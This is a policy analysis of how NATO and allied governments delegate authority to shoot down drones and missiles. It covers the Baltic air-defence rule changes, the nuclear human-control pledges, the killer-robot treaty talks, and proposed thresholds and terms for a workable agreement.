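On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is meant to speed up the use of AI while preserving the chain of command. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public.

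Analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, even though software further back in the process increasingly chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. They would treat that software as a weapon system too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms. Bondar and Mande's case is stronger when it comes to predelegation, because a single program directing many batteries could cause many mistaken shots, even if each interceptor is a simple guided missile.

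In a separate American order in September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay when they approve defences against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take about ten days, and anyone who refuses a request has to explain why in writing. The order speeds up approval of the equipment but does not change the rules for using it, according to the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A crew could therefore receive a new jammer in weeks but still need permission to switch it on.

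### NATO's principles and the shared cloud

NATO adopted its AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The strategy's six principles of responsible use include reliability and people's ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In The Cove's comparison of national rules, NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while Britain's policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive also uses the word "appropriate". Governments that use this word can still disagree about what is appropriate when a missile is 45 seconds away.

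In NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, allied leaders announced that they were developing "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". The pledge is one sentence among commitments on missile defence and uncrewed systems. A shared cloud could let a Polish radar operator and a German missile crew see the same track at the same time, but the declaration does not specify what action either may take in response.

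| Text | Event that starts a response | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–South Korean plan, 2013 | A local attack; definition not public | Not public | South Korea leads; US supports |
| NATO cyber statements, 2014 and 2021 | A serious attack, or several together | Not fixed | North Atlantic Council, then each ally |
| US cyber law, 2018 | A continuing campaign by one of four named states | Proportional disruption | US national leaders, then Cyber Command |
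| Directive 3000.09 | None | None | Left to rules of engagement |
| NATO AI principles | None | None | People stay responsible, ranks not specified |
| Ankara declaration | None | None | Not addressed |

NATO's public texts on AI contain no common response trigger. Sharing better information cannot make up for that, because allies would still value the losses differently. In the delegation model, firing has the lower expected loss if the chance that a track is hostile is above *M*/(*L* + *M*), where *L* is the loss from an unanswered attack and *M* is the loss from a mistaken response. If *M* is 40, a country under a drone's path with an *L* of 100 should fire above 29%, while a distant ally with an *L* of 20 should fire only above 67%. If the software puts the chance at 50%, the first country should fire and the second should hold fire.

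Sharing software before agreeing on rules also creates a technical risk. In Erskine's collection, Deeks suggests that Australia and its closest intelligence partners test their AI systems with and against each other to see how they interact. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call for a common vocabulary among the United States, its allies and their suppliers. Both proposals are modest and would help allies write a trigger that every crew understands the same way.

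### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined either statement.

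The Lima statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, whereas the earlier pledge by the three Western allies also covers the information that reaches a leader. Under the Lima statement, a president who had six minutes and relied entirely on an AI system's warning would still count as making the decision. Neither statement provides for inspection, and an outsider could hardly tell by looking at a missile base whether software had a part in the order to launch.

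Human control also does not rule out predelegation. An officer who launches under authority granted years earlier is human, as were the crew in the bunker of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system. The two presidents restricted delegation to machines but left open how far down the ranks authority may go. Preventing a mistaken launch by an isolated commander would require different wording.

American domestic rules have become less clear since Lima. Guidance issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 prohibited AI uses that would remove a human from the loop in actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded the memorandum and "associated guidance", so the prohibition has presumably lapsed. Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, it is still national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human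 actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but a future administration could interpret that principle in several ways.

### Agreements with opponents

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help in the hours after a mistaken shot, when first reports are often wrong. It can do little in the minutes before one unless the two countries agree on what they must report and how soon. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war.

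The two Koreas went further in September 2018 and agreed on a sequence of responses. On land and at sea, a unit had to broadcast two warnings and fire two warning shots before taking military action, and in the air the sequence had four steps. Each side knew what the other's officers were supposed to do, so a warning shot was less likely to look like the start of an attack. But the sequence relied on an intruder hearing a warning and turning back, which a drone flying a programmed route might not do. The agreement also depended on political relations. South Korea suspended part of it in November 2023, North Korea then abandoned it, and South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024.

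Negotiations on autonomous weapons involve many more governments and have produced less. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, where any country can block a decision. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). American and Russian delegates had first weakened the text by securing the removal of a requirement that a person verify a target selected by AI before a strike, according to the Washington Post's account in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. They also removed requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably".

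The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not started negotiating a binding treaty, and pointed to 163 states that had called for an instrument the month before. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

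Among NATO members, Belgium helped propose formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and the United States resisted them. If Belgium later accepted a duty to verify every target and the United States did not, two neighbouring batteries under SACEUR could face the same raid with different legal limits. Belgium would then need either a national caveat or an exception for missile defence. A treaty could settle whether a person must check the target, but it would probably not settle who may order a shot or how much damage justifies it.

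### The threshold Russia has declared

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use after reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched at Russia or its allies. The new version extends this to reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. It also allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

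Russia's clause on air attacks is worded more like a response trigger than anything NATO has published on AI. It describes something a radar can observe, names a possible response and identifies who decides. But it permits nuclear use without requiring it, and it does not define "massive". Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. The real threshold is therefore probably much higher than the wording suggests, or depends on what the drones hit and who sent them.

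Russian leaders might react differently to drones from NATO countries. Russia's doctrine treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, so Russia could treat a strike that one government had delegated to its own commander as an attack by all 32 allies. Shooting down drones over allied territory does not meet the air-attack condition, because nothing crosses into Russia. A large automated counterattack on the launch sites might meet it within minutes, before the other allies knew that one of them had fired.

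## NATO's air defence rules after the drone incursions of 2025 and 2026

Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, and NATO governments spent most of the next ten months discussing how much freedom to give their military commander in responding to such intrusions. They changed the rules at their summit in Ankara in July 2026. The new rules are secret, so outsiders can only infer what they permit from ministers' remarks, press reports and official web pages, which are not fully consistent.

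### From Poland to Lithuania

About twenty drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September 2025, according to Adevărul's *NATO trece de la poliție aeriană la un nou sistem de apărare*, a Romanian account of Business Insider's reporting. Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them, under two chains of authority. The Dutch F-35s that fired were under NATO command and control, according to Senate testimony by General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR (DefenseScoop, 2026). Polish pilots were defending their own country's airspace, and Poland said it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission (Defense One, 2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine called the night the alliance's first air-to-air engagement with Russia in collective self-defence.

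Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's military committee, said that month that the decision might rest with the pilot or go up to SACEUR, depending on the threat. Some pilots could therefore probably fire without asking a national government even before NATO changed its rules.

On 19 September 2025, three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Italian, Finnish and Swedish jets escorted them out, and nobody fired. NATO officials told RFE/RL (2025) that clearance to shoot is much easier to get for a drone, especially one heading towards critical infrastructure, than for a crewed jet. Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams also treated drones and crewed aircraft differently, retaliating only for the loss of crewed aircraft.

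More incidents followed in 2026.

| Date | Place | What arrived | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Türkiye | Iranian ballistic missiles | NATO forces intercepted missiles |
| 19 May | Estonia | A stray Ukrainian drone | A Romanian F-16 shot it down |
| 29 May | Galați, Romania | A Russian Geran-2 attack drone | It hit a block of flats and injured two people |
| 8 June | Latvia | A stray Ukrainian drone | A French Rafale shot it down |
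| Mid-September | Lithuania | A drone, probably Russian | Italian jets shot it down |
| October | Black Sea, off Romania | Two jet-powered attack drones | Romanian F-16s shot them down |

The shots over Estonia and Latvia were the first in the 22 years of NATO's Baltic mission, according to Großwald's defence newsletter article *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Latvia's defence minister said NATO command made the decision to fire on 8 June, a month before the summit. Großwald concludes that the new rules formalised what the mission had already begun to do as an exception.

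Digi24's *NATO anunță că va extinde misiunea de poliție aeriană din regiunea baltică* reports that most of the recent incursions involved Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming had pushed off course, but European officials quoted by Adevărul attribute many incursions to Russian drones. The drones' origin probably varies by country. The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO authorizes Baltic fighter jets to shoot down drones and aerial threats* reports that the drones shot down over Estonia and Latvia were Ukrainian, while the one that hit Galați was Russian.

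The Galați drone carried at least 30 kg of explosive, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Galați lies roughly 15 km from Ukraine, and a slow drone covers that distance in five minutes. If identification takes one minute and interception two, as in the earlier time budget, two minutes remain for the decision. Radar may follow a drone over Ukraine for longer than that. Allies can use the extra warning to prepare but not to shoot earlier, because they still had no consensus in December 2026 on firing over Ukraine.

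### From escorting to engaging

NATO began its air policing mission in 1961. When an aircraft strayed into allied airspace or behaved suspiciously near it, fighters took off, identified it and escorted it. In Ankara, President Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania called this a peacetime mission and a form of deterrence, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Air defence also involves stopping an attack, by force if necessary. According to NATO, it uses ground-based missiles, ships and counter-drone weapons in addition to fighters, and covers drones and cruise missiles as well as aircraft.

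In *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, Lieutenant General Jason Hinds (2026), the commander of NATO's air forces, distinguishes the two missions more sharply, describing policing as law enforcement and defence as warfighting. These labels overstate the change a little, because fighters on the policing mission shot down two drones, but they can affect what a crew expects to find. NATO says its air defence also operates in peacetime, when nearly everything in the sky is harmless. A crew that thinks it is fighting a war may be quicker to treat an unidentified track as hostile, as the captain of the USS Vincennes did with Flight 655.

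Ballistic missile defence has long relied on rules that allies agree beforehand. A ballistic missile fired from 1,000 km away lands after about eight minutes, so a ten-minute call to a minister would end too late. At their 2012 Chicago summit, allied leaders announced an interim missile defence capability and declared that the Council agrees the command rules in advance because flight times are so short. The rules had to take account of the consequences of an interception, which presumably include falling debris. The leaders also promised full political control, which in practice the Council can exercise by writing the rules, since it would hardly have time to judge each missile.

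Radmila Shekerinska, NATO's deputy secretary general, said in July 2026 that NATO had intercepted ballistic missiles launched from Iran against Türkiye. Who gave the order does not appear to be public.

These interceptions are a good precedent for acting without a fresh political decision, but drones are a harder case. Almost nothing harmless flies like a ballistic missile, although a Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for one in 2003. A small propeller plane can fly at about the same speed and height as a slow attack drone. In the delegation model, moving from missiles to drones raises *f*, the chance that the commander fires on a false alarm. It also raises *q*, the chance that a minister answers in time, if the drone is slow and still far away. Both changes weaken the case for delegating, so rules that work for missiles need extra conditions for drones.

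### What governments proposed in June

In September 2025 Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, called for an air defence mission with rules of engagement suited to it, according to Daily Sabah. Governments had been discussing removing national caveats since at least October, and early in 2026 Grynkewich presented the 32 allied ambassadors with proposals for more flexibility. An alliance official told Politico that the missiles fired at Türkiye had made a common approach more urgent, European Pravda reported. The official added that countries always turn to NATO when a drone enters their airspace, but that NATO needs them to do their part by dropping restrictions.

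Politico reported on 12 June that allies expected to approve a proposal at the summit to let Grynkewich move air defence units around the alliance and set their alert levels without formal approval from each capital. The proposal would also formally add missile defence systems to the fighters' mission. DroneXL (2026), European Pravda and the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV all describe the proposal this way, as does the passage of Politico's report in The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones*.

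Natoaktual.cz, a Czech site about NATO, also credits Politico but reports that SACEUR could immediately order suspicious objects shot down without waiting for governments to consent. The site probably overstated Politico's report, since the quoted passage concerns movement and alert levels, a much smaller power. Several headlines about "more authority to shoot down drones" also failed to distinguish between the two powers.

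Authority over alert levels can still determine whether anyone is able to fire. If jets need 15 minutes to take off, a slow drone first seen 25 km from its target will reach it more than six minutes before they leave the ground. A battery near Galați with restrictive rules may also protect the city better than one 300 km away with permissive rules. Such powers carry some risk of escalation, because Russia can see units move and alert levels rise, and during a crisis it may mistake them for preparations to attack.

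### What they adopted in July

Baltic leaders described a bigger change in Ankara than Politico had reported. According to a Reuters report relayed by LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, pilots no longer needed further political approval from capitals to destroy objects that posed a direct threat. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany would decide. Großwald quotes him as saying "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". The pilot can fire only once somebody has identified the threat and ruled out undue harm on the ground, and national caveats can still prevent a shot.

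Pevkur was more guarded with the newspaper Postimees. He said the main difference lay in the authorities granted to SACEUR and the pilots but declined to give details, according to ERR News' summary of the interview in *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026).

NATO has published even less about it. NATO's (2026) list of summit decisions includes more than $40 billion for counter-drone equipment over five years but nothing on SACEUR's powers. The leaders' declaration lists air and missile defence as something to invest in. According to NATO's page on air defence, updated in October, SACEUR has overall responsibility for conducting it, but the page does not specify who gives the order to fire.

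| Account | SACEUR moves units and sets alert levels | Shots without fresh approval from capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, as most outlets relayed it, June | Yes | Not stated |
| Natoaktual.cz, June | Not stated | Yes, on SACEUR's order |
| Reuters, as LB.ua relayed it, July | Not stated | Yes, for pilots in the Baltic mission |
| Pevkur in Postimees, July | Wider authority, no details | Wider authority, no details |
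| NATO, October | SACEUR directs the mission | Not stated |

There is fairly good evidence that pilots on the Baltic mission no longer need a political decision for each shot. Reuters, Pevkur and Digi24 all say so, though they draw on the same few officials. Those officials had asked for the change and had reason to make it sound strong because they wanted Russia to hear about it. Evidence for the rest of the alliance is much weaker. No public statement shows that all 32 governments have dropped their caveats, or that the new rule covers ground batteries in Spain as well as fighters over Estonia. Birchall's description of a patchwork of national procedures could therefore still hold outside the Baltic region.

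Natoaktual.cz seems to have been wrong about the June report but closer to the outcome in July. It may still have named the wrong person, because in Pevkur's account the order comes from Uedem, several levels below SACEUR, who could not personally judge every drone that crosses a border.

Allies may help deter intrusions by announcing that pilots can fire quickly, as Schelling's argument about commitment suggests, and they can do this without publishing the exact conditions for firing. But if the conditions stay secret, neither the public nor a crew from an ally that has not seen them can check whether they are sensible.

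The mission formally changed on 1 August, immediately after Turkish F-16s took over at the Ämari air base, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. Lithuania's defence ministry confirmed the switch in September and said NATO could now send air defences more quickly to where it most needs them, Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reported. Italian jets on the mission had just shot down the drone over Kaišiadorys, a district in central Lithuania. This was an early use of force under the new arrangement, but Lithuania's public confirmation does not show whether the pilot, Uedem or somebody else made the decision to fire.

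### The plan behind the mission

The Baltic change is part of a wider revision of NATO's standing defence plan for air and missile defence. Grynkewich told the Senate in March that NATO was rewriting the plan for the first time in decades. NATO adopted the update in Ankara, including the move from air policing to air defence, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026).

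*Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reported that by mid-September Hinds was putting the new plan into effect. Centrum.cz's *Střela za víc než milion dolarů na dron za desítky tisíc* calls the plan Standing Defence Plan 12000. Hinds had written in April about a rewrite of Plan 11000, so Plan 12000 may be that rewrite under a new number. According to 72 News, a Russian outlet that summarised Altman's article, Grynkewich also told Hinds to fully implement Eastern Sentry, the operation NATO launched two days after the drones entered Poland.

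According to Adevărul, an unnamed NATO official told Business Insider that the new framework includes fighters on alert, ground-based air defences, helicopters, mobile teams that shoot at drones, and new sensors that allies place under NATO command. The description does not cover who may use them or what would trigger their use.

Grynkewich told Reuters on 24 September that he was confident he now had the authorities he needed to deter aggression against the alliance, according to Newsit, a Greek news site. He was discussing the danger of a Russian attack in general, and his remark does not establish that he can order a shootdown over every ally's territory.

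### What national law allows

A pilot or battery crew also has to obey national law. One shot can involve two governments, because an Italian pilot over Lithuania is accountable to the Italian government while any wreckage would land in Lithuania. If either country's law requires a minister's approval, a faster order from Uedem saves no time.

Governments passed several of these laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they were worried about hijacked airliners. A German law of 2005 let the defence minister order such an aircraft shot down. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2006 because the state would be killing innocent passengers to save other people. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected a similar power in 2008. In 2013 the German court also ruled that only the full federal cabinet could decide to deploy the armed forces in a major disaster, even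 when time was short, although assembling the cabinet takes much longer than telephoning one minister.

Governments have given their forces more freedom to fire on drones than on crewed aircraft. Nobody is aboard a drone, so the German court's main objection does not apply. Lithuania's parliament widened the army's power to shoot down drones in September 2025. Germany's cabinet approved a bill that November to let the armed forces fire on drones when the police cannot stop them. A Romanian law of 2025 allows the armed forces to destroy drones that enter the country's airspace illegally. Its implementing rules reportedly let military commanders make the decision for drones but leave it to the defence minister for crewed aircraft.

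Romania's division of authority is the clearest example of matching the decision-maker's rank to the possible harm. But if a radar operator mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, the decision goes to the commander instead of the minister.

### Objections to faster shots

Governments give up some control when an allied officer may order force over their territory. Großwald points out that NATO's military command, rather than a national government, is now responsible for a mistaken shot over Vilnius. Lithuanian voters cannot dismiss an officer at Uedem. But Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, which have no fighters of their own, pressed for the change. Before it, they relied on pilots whose governments could each impose different limits. They still have a say in the rules through the Council, and a government that supplies jets can keep a caveat if it objects strongly enough.

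Debris from a downed drone, and from the missile that hit it, can endanger people on the ground. During the Polish incursion, a house in the village of Wyryki was damaged, though nobody was hurt. A Polish minister later said the evidence pointed to a missile from one of Poland's own jets. Three days later, Romanian F-16s followed a drone and came close to shooting it down. Romanian officials said the pilots had permission to fire but held back after considering the risk to people below. Delegation worked as intended in that case, because the pilots could also decide not to shoot.

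Holding fire over a town is safer only if the drone will probably land somewhere less populated. The drone that hit Galați reached a block of flats with its explosive on board. A pilot who sees a drone approaching a city should, if possible, fire before it gets there, but a slow approval process may delay the shot until the drone has passed the empty land or water where debris would do least harm. Faster authority to fire can therefore reduce the danger on the ground, provided the pilot uses the extra time to choose a safer place to shoot the drone down.

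The most serious worry is that a crew will shoot down a civil aircraft, as has happened before. Poland closed several airports during the incursion, and Poland and Latvia later restricted low-level flights near their eastern borders. Such restrictions leave fewer harmless aircraft for a crew to mistake for targets, but a government can keep them in place for months much more easily over a strip of countryside than over the approaches to a capital's airport.

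Stray Ukrainian drones are another reason to keep retaliation separate from interception. Shooting one down only destroys a weapon Ukraine had already lost, but striking Russia in response to one would be a disaster. Știrile ProTV describes a similar incident at sea, in which a naval drone blew itself up in the Romanian port of Constanța about a week after the Galați strike. Ukraine later said it had lost control of several drones, possibly because of jamming, so retaliation against Russia that morning would probably have targeted the wrong country.

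Russia's reaction is harder to predict. It denied responsibility after each of the incursions of September 2025, Proto Thema reported, which makes it harder for Russia to complain when a drone is shot down. Russia is not publicly known to have attacked an ally after any of the shootdowns. The rules for crewed aircraft are less clear. President Trump said in September 2025 that NATO countries should shoot down Russian aircraft that violate their airspace. When asked whether NATO could do so, Grynkewich said it would judge each case separately, according to Parapolitika. Allies have not said publicly whether the Ankara rules changed this. If a pilot may now fire on a Russian fighter without asking a national government, the rules delegate a decision that could start a war. Pevkur's remark about the button leaves that possibility open, but allies who reviewed such cases individually in 2025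 had good reasons to continue.

### Numbers, cost and the place of AI

None of these incidents required AI on the attacking side. Stray drones crossed the border because their navigation had failed, and the drone that struck Galați was a cheap type that Russia launches in large numbers. Governments came under pressure to decide faster because drones arrived often, in groups and close to the border.

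Even when authority to fire is delegated, the defender still has to pay for each interception. An air-to-air missile from an F-16 costs more than $1 million and an attack drone costs tens of thousands, according to Centrum.cz. Firing one missile at each of 200 drones would cost over $200 million, while the drones would cost perhaps $10 million at $50,000 each. An F-15E can carry up to 42 cheaper laser-guided rockets, so five aircraft could in theory deal with 200 drones if every rocket hit. But the crews would have to keep a laser on each target, and a pilot managing dozens of targets in a few minutes has little time to examine any of them.

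In November NATO opened a marketplace to speed up purchases of counter-drone technology (NATO, 2026). Cheaper weapons would make it affordable to fire more often, which would also give crews more chances to fire by mistake. A government that buys them therefore has to recheck whether it can still accept the error rate it tolerated with a few expensive missiles.

The reforms give authority to people. Hinds writes that fast combat leaves no time for burdensome political approval during an engagement. He wants NATO to adapt its rules of engagement so that forces close to the threat can act. He also wants AI and automation to speed up decisions, and says NATO is deploying Maven to combine data from many sensors. He hopes to cut the time between detection and a hit to seconds.

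These two aims can conflict. A pilot with authority to fire can usefully check the software if he has time to look at the object himself, as a fighter pilot beside a slow drone often does. An officer at Uedem who sees only a label on a screen and has a few seconds to accept it is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Fighter crews fired in the Baltic shootdowns and over the Black Sea, and no public account of these incidents describes a weapon choosing the target. Human involvement in the interceptions of Iranian missiles is less clear. Missile defence systems automate much of the tracking and aiming, and some can also fire automatically, but NATO has not said which mode its forces used or whether a person approved each interceptor. Ground-based counter-drone systems may raise the question of human approval sooner than fighters do, because a crew facing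 200 drones has a much stronger reason to switch to automatic fire than a pilot following one. Allies would have to decide separately whether a battery may fire without its crew's approval, because permission for a pilot to fire without asking a capital does not cover that.

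## How allies could set thresholds and limit delegated authority

Kunertova warned in March 2026 that short decision times would paralyse NATO unless allies agreed on response triggers and predelegated authority. She expects these agreements to reduce the risk of escalation as well. Authority to act lets an officer respond in time. A shared understanding of thresholds does not speed up the response, but it makes the officer less likely to cross one unknowingly. A government that delegates authority without settling thresholds may therefore reduce the risk of paralysis but increase the risk of escalation.

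Predelegation can reduce the risk of escalation when an unanswered attack could widen the war. A drone that kills people creates pressure to retaliate, and shooting it down in time prevents that pressure. With the numbers first used in the delegation model, delegation lowers the risk of a wider war only if a mistaken shot is less than 42% as likely to cause one as an unanswered attack. For example, if 5% of unanswered attacks would widen the war, delegation lowers the risk only if fewer than about 2% of mistaken shots would.

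As in the earlier model, interception over one's own territory probably passes this test and a strike on a launch site in Russia does not. Predelegation can therefore reduce both dangers only if it is limited to interception. Kunertova's recommendation depends heavily on which responses would be delegated, but she does not specify them.

### Private clarity and public ambiguity

Kunertova also advises NATO to deter by ambiguity. Adversaries should know that deliberate interference with NATO's decision-support systems could have serious consequences, but not exactly where the threshold lies or what the response would be. This is compatible with her call for clear thresholds, because a battery crew needs exact conditions and allied governments need to know what they have authorised, but an opponent needs to know only enough to be careful.

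An agreement could meet these needs with three documents. In a public statement, allies would name what they protect and announce that their crews may act. A secret document, approved by the North Atlantic Council, would set the thresholds and the limits on each response. Local orders would contain the distances, speeds and codes, which commanders could change often so that a leaked copy would soon be out of date. The Baltic rules of July 2026 already seem to combine a public announcement with secret conditions.

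Ambiguity makes inadvertent escalation more likely, because an opponent cannot avoid a threshold it does not know about. Kunertova's version limits this problem by naming what others must leave alone, though it leaves open how much tampering NATO would tolerate. Allies could also publish some limits on themselves, such as a rule that only governments can order a strike across a border. The statement would reveal who decides but not what they will decide, so it would not give Russia a safe place for its launchers. But a Russian officer who saw interceptors taking off would have less reason to expect missiles to follow automatically.

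Kunertova wants NATO's sensitive AI systems to be a black box to adversaries, without weakening accountability inside the alliance. Allied commanders therefore need to understand how these systems behave. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet their legal duties. If an ally shares software but keeps its test results secret, other countries' officers cannot judge when to distrust the software.

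### The terms of an agreement

A usable agreement has to settle nine things. The examples below are invented and cover only the shooting down of drones over allied territory.

| Term | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Effect that counts | A significant attack | An uncrewed aircraft less than 50 km from a listed site and flying towards it |
| Evidence | Reliable information | Two sensors of different kinds agree, or a pilot has seen it |
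| Who may act | The responsible commander | The duty controller at Uedem, or the battery commander if the link fails |
| Response | Appropriate measures | Jamming and interception, but no attack on targets on the ground |
| Place | The Baltic region | Inside the airspace of the allies listed |
| Duration | Until further notice | 90 days, or until the software changes |
| What a machine may do alone | Whatever allows appropriate human judgement | Track and recommend, and fire only in a mode that a named officer has switched on |
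| Recall | Subject to political control | The Council, SACEUR or the host government can suspend the authority with a coded message |
| Reporting | As soon as possible | Tell the host government within five minutes and keep all recordings |

The usable wording leaves out whether the drone uses AI and who sent it. A crew usually cannot tell whether software or a distant pilot is steering the drone, and cannot know in time who sent it.

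Kunertova asks for clear rules of engagement for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but does not draft any. The wording above separates permission to order a shot from permission to let the battery choose its own targets, so an officer with the first does not automatically have the second. Commanders could reserve automatic fire for large raids and require an officer to switch it on each time.

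Crews need to know that a recall order is genuine. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article by Lin-Greenberg, warns that enemies could use AI to imitate an allied commander's voice. Troops in a multinational force may be easier to fool because they know less about one another's procedures. In 2019 criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and told an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars to them. A false order to stop, sent during a raid, could do as much damage as a false order to fire. A crew that receives an unverified stop order could switch off automatic fire at once but keep shooting at drones that are about to hit something while it verifies the order.

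Commanders cannot recall some weapons. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, points out that an autonomous system without a radio link may go on fighting after leaders have agreed to stop. British and American troops likewise fought the Battle of New Orleans, in the War of 1812, after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly. An autonomous drone that can search for targets for six hours could keep breaking a ceasefire for that long, whatever the agreement says about recall. Allies could therefore limit delegated use of such weapons to short periods, or to areas where they could do little harm.

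### A drone raid on Latvia

Suppose 60 slow drones fly into Latvia from Russia, followed by a crewed Russian fighter. Radar first detects the drones at the border, 50 km from an oil depot. After the earlier allowances for identification and interception, the defenders have 13 minutes 40 seconds to decide, which is less than 14 seconds per drone if one officer approves each shot.

The table gives four possible responses. On a scale where letting the attack succeed does 100 units of harm, the assumed harm from a mistaken response is 2 for jamming, 20 for shooting down drones, 1,000 for shooting down the fighter and 20,000 for striking the launch site. The earlier formula, *M*/(*L* + *M*), then gives the minimum chance of a real attack needed to justify each response.

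| Response | Can a mistake be undone? | Minimum chance that the attack is real | Who may order it | What a machine may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam the drones | Mostly, by switching off the jammer | 2% | Battery commander | Jam agreed frequencies for a few minutes |
| Shoot down the drones over Latvia | No, but the owner can be compensated | 17% | Duty controller at Uedem, or the battery commander if the link fails | Aim and recommend, or fire if an officer has switched on automatic mode |
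| Shoot down the fighter over Latvia | No, and its crew may die | 91% | Latvia's defence minister, with SACEUR | Track and warn |
| Strike the launch site in Russia | No, and Russia may strike back | 99.5% | Heads of government, after consulting the Council | Collect evidence |

Allies should delegate less authority as mistakes become harder to undo. If a junior officer jams the wrong aircraft, a superior can correct the mistake a minute later, so letting the officer act first does little harm. Nobody can correct a missile strike afterwards, so any check has to come before it. The invented costs could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the order of the four responses. A government that put the cost of mistakenly shooting down the fighter at 500 would still want to be 83% sure before firing.

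Striking the launch site is also less urgent, because destroying it would not stop the 60 drones already in the air. The best argument for delegating the decision anyway is that a mobile launcher may drive away. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg expects AI to find such targets faster, leaving allies little time to debate before the targets disperse. A launcher that escapes may fire again the next night, but the defenders could then intercept those drones too. Governments can also save time by preparing strike options in advance while keeping the decision for themselves.

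The Forge describes how a strike of this kind escalated. On 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, then attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that attack, and Israel responded by hitting Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia stepped in. Shooting down the drone was the least dangerous of Israel's moves, and each later move gave the other side a reason to respond. Israeli leaders chose to strike the base, so the case does not show what an officer with delegated authority would do.

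After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump ordered strikes on Iran, then cancelled them less than an hour before they were due. The United States instead used cyberattacks against Iranian radars and missile batteries. Delegating the decision in advance would have taken away the president's time to reconsider, and an officer with standing orders to retaliate might have gone ahead with the strikes.

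Jamming is easy to delegate but may achieve little. According to Kunertova, it works on drones that communicate with one another during the attack, but in one of her future scenarios it has largely stopped working against drones that need no communication links. A jammed drone may also stray into a neighbouring country, as some Ukrainian drones have done. An agreement should therefore limit where crews may jam, and let them shoot while jamming instead of waiting to see whether it has worked. If they waited three minutes, jamming would have to stop at least 14 of the 60 drones to give the officer more time for each remaining drone than without the wait.

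### Attacks on the software

An enemy may attack the systems that defenders use to detect drones. Kunertova's experts thought the most likely methods were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation that confuses the algorithms, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. She argues that if a unit cannot operate without its AI system, a successful attack on that system may justify a stronger response than the usual exchange of cyberattacks.

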